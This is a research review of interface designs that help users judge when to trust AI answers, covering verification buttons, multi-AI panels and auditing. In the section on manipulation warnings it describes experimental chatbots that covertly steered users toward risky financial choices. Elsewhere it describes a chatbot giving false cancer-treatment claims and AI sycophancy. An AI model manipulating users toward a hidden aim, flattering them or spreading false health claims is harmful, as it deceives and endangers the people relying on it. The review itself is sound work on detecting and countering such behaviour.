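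Designers can also leave part of the reasoning to the user. In *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making*, 264 people looked for the shortest path through a network and 210 corrected spelling and grammar. Giving them only a partial explanation of the AI's solution reduced over-reliance.

These steps can also do harm. *Who Does What?* (2026) cites research in which such steps made people defer to the machine more, and notes that doctors can tire of repeated alerts. In an experiment described in *Who Thinks First?* (2026), early access to a language model helped people think critically when they were short of time but could make them worse at it when they had enough time. A think-first step is therefore most promising when users have enough time and some knowledge of the subject, since it does little for someone who has no idea what the answer might be.

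### Tools for checking answers

Users who don't know something can look it up elsewhere. *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) describes an experiment by Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar in which 477 people tried what they thought was a new AI health assistant. The chatbot gave everyone false information, such as that ginger can treat cancer more effectively than chemotherapy. People found the information more credible when the chatbot was more conversational.

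One group of participants saw a small icon warning that the information might be wrong. A second group could click a button to check whether evidence supported the answer, and a third had to click it before continuing. A fourth group had no way to check. The icon did not lower trust, which fell only among people who clicked a button. Nearly half of those who could choose whether to click did so.

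Some of the people who clicked had chosen to, so they may already have been more sceptical. Because the chatbot was always wrong, the experiment cannot show whether checking helps people tell good answers from bad ones. A good tool should also increase trust in correct answers.

Links to sources are a simpler way to help users check an answer, but they can make users trust it even if nobody opens them. According to *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026), access to sources may help people identify wrong answers, but citations can increase trust even when they barely support the claim. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who made more use of the evidence behind the AI's answers tended to say they relied on the AI less, while those who made more use of its explanations tended to say they relied on it more. This is only a correlation, but it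 fits the idea that evidence lets people judge an answer independently, whereas an explanation comes from the same system as the answer.

Checking takes time, so it helps to know which claims to check. Suppose an AI's report contains 100 claims, 20 of them false, and the user has time to check 20. If she picks claims at random, she will find about four of the false ones. If the AI marks 30 claims as doubtful and 15 of those are false, she will find about ten by checking 20 of the 30. Expressed uncertainty may be most useful as a guide to checking, although the reasoning-step scores in the medical experiment had the opposite effect.

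### Warnings about manipulation

An AI with a hidden aim can mislead people without saying anything false, so checking its facts may not protect them. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) tested a chat interface that points out manipulation as it happens. They recruited 488 Americans to ask for advice from a chatbot that secretly pursued a harmful goal, such as steering people who asked about money towards risky decisions.

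About half the participants used the DISARM interface. After the chatbot's third reply, they saw a notice that the chatbot could be manipulative. Tags then marked each reply that used emotional, cognitive or social pressure. Participants could open a reply to see the manipulative phrase highlighted, with an explanation of how it might influence them and what goal it might serve.

Before and after the conversation, participants rated their belief in a statement the chatbot was trying to promote. On a 100-point scale, belief rose by 15.3 points without the disclosures and 3.3 points with them. Participants who saw the disclosures also rated the advice as more biased, at 5.55 out of 7 compared with 4.30. They had much less trust in the chatbot's integrity and benevolence, which were the problem, while their view of its capability fell less.

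DISARM worked much better than telling people that a bank's chatbot might profit from their choice of fund, which made no difference in the investment experiment. DISARM may have succeeded because it showed people how each reply was meant to influence them. A general disclosure leaves them to work that out, and it can backfire when the adviser is human.

The experiment was an easy test in two respects. First, the chatbot planned its tactics before writing each reply, and DISARM displayed that plan. A real product would have to infer the tactics from the text, which is difficult even for people. When two of the researchers independently labelled 100 replies, their agreement was only moderate, and an AI classifier agreed with them barely more than chance would predict.

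Second, the chatbot was manipulative in both groups, so nobody knows how the warnings would affect trust in an honest one. Suppose that 5% of an assistant's replies are manipulative, and a detector catches 90% of these but also flags 10% of the honest replies. Out of 1,000 replies, it would flag 45 manipulative ones and 95 honest ones. Users might learn to ignore the warnings or to distrust good advice.

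By the end of the study, after participants had learned what the chatbot was doing, both groups trusted AI assistants in general less, so the warnings were not the main cause. However, people who had used DISARM lost more of their belief that AI assistants have users' best interests in mind. If most assistants are honest, some of that loss could lead people to rely on them too little.

### Asking several AI advisers

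A user can also compare answers from different systems. In *More Isn't Always Better*, Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) asked a total of 348 people to predict incomes, reoffending and whether a speed dater would want to meet their partner again. The experiments included panels of one, three or five AIs, each of which was right 70% of the time.

People were more accurate with a small panel of AI advisers than with a single AI, but adding more advisers brought no further benefit. They relied too much on the panel when its members largely agreed. A single dissenter reduced the pressure to conform, but wide disagreement confused people. People found more human-like AIs more useful in some tasks, but did not conform to them more on average.

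Agreement among advisers is stronger evidence when their errors are unrelated. If three advisers are each right 70% of the time on yes-or-no questions and their errors are unrelated, the majority is right 78% of the time, and a unanimous answer is right 93% of the time. If they always make the same errors, a unanimous answer is right only 70% of the time. The AIs in this study were simple models trained on the same data, so their errors were probably related. Commercial chatbots may also share errors if they learned from similar text.

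A panel should show users how often its members have been wrong together, as well as how many of them agree. However, users then have several explanations to read, and they may give up if these conflict.

### Who should bear the burden

One objection to all these designs is that users cannot check what they do not know. In the study by Steyvers and colleagues, participants who overrode the models did worse than the models. Mirsky and colleagues point out that asking a person to approve an AI agent's decisions achieves little if she lacks the context, time or expertise to judge them, and that constant requests for approval are a burden.

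Some errors are impossible to spot from the answer alone. Schemmer and colleagues distinguish systematic errors, which follow a pattern that people might learn, from random ones, which do not. If all of an AI's errors are random, the user's best policy is to always follow it if it is more accurate than she is, and never follow it otherwise. In that case, no interface could help her decide case by case, so she needs a more accurate AI or one that declines to answer when it is likely to be wrong.

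This is an argument for placing most of the burden on developers, auditors and regulators. Developers can reduce guessing, and the large differences between current models suggest many could do much more. Central testing is also far more efficient than leaving users to check answers individually. If checking an answer takes two minutes, an auditor can check 3,000 answers in 100 hours. If a million users each check one answer, they spend more than 33,000 hours and may never learn what the others found.

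But users have to trust outside ratings too. An auditor may depend on the developer for money or access, and most users cannot judge whether its tests are any good. They may even treat a bad rating of a favourite chatbot as a reason to distrust the auditor, just as a listener convinced of a claim may lose confidence in a fact-checker who rejects it.

Ratings are still easier to verify than millions of separate answers, because rival auditors can repeat the tests. Mirsky and colleagues point to models of reputation that combine third-party reports with direct experience, and users can do something similar. Suppose an auditor reports that an AI is right 95% of the time. A nurse checks ten of its answers about her own field and finds four errors. If the rating applied to her questions, she would find four or more errors in only about one in a thousand such checks. She can conclude that she shouldn't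 rely on the rating without knowing whether the auditor was dishonest or tested different subjects.

Mirsky and colleagues also mention mechanism design, which aims to set up incentives that make honest reporting the best strategy. This approach depends on assumptions about what participants want and know. Paying auditors from a common fund, for example, would remove one reason to please a developer but would not improve the auditors' tests.

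Outside testing cannot fully replace the user's judgement. An auditor can measure how often an AI gets questions about medicines wrong, but only the patient knows whether she has told the AI about her allergy and what she will do with the answer.

### Which causes the designs address

Each design addresses a different reason for misplaced trust.

| Cause | Design |
|---|---|
| Users do not find out about errors | Track records and checking tools |
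| Answers sound equally confident whether right or wrong | Expressed uncertainty |
| Users accept an answer without considering alternatives | Think-first steps and dissenting advisers |
| The AI has a hidden aim | Warnings about manipulation |
| Users prefer an AI that agrees with them | Warnings help only if the AI uses obvious flattery |
| Users forget where a claim came from | None of these |
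| Users approve of a falsehood or want something other than accuracy | None of these |

Think-first steps, in which users give their own answer before seeing the chatbot's, could make sycophancy worse. If the chatbot can see the user's answer, it may just agree with it. A designer could prevent this by having the AI commit to an answer before it sees the user's, which would also make agreement between the two more informative.

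Forgetting is harder to prevent because the displays, like a chatbot's general notice, are lost when someone copies an answer. Smith and colleagues measured beliefs immediately after the conversation, so their results don't show whether the protection lasts. It might fade if people remember the chatbot's arguments but forget the warnings. Measuring beliefs again a month later would test this.

Better information about accuracy will also have little effect on people who are not looking for accuracy, such as voters who enjoy a campaign chatbot's exaggerations.
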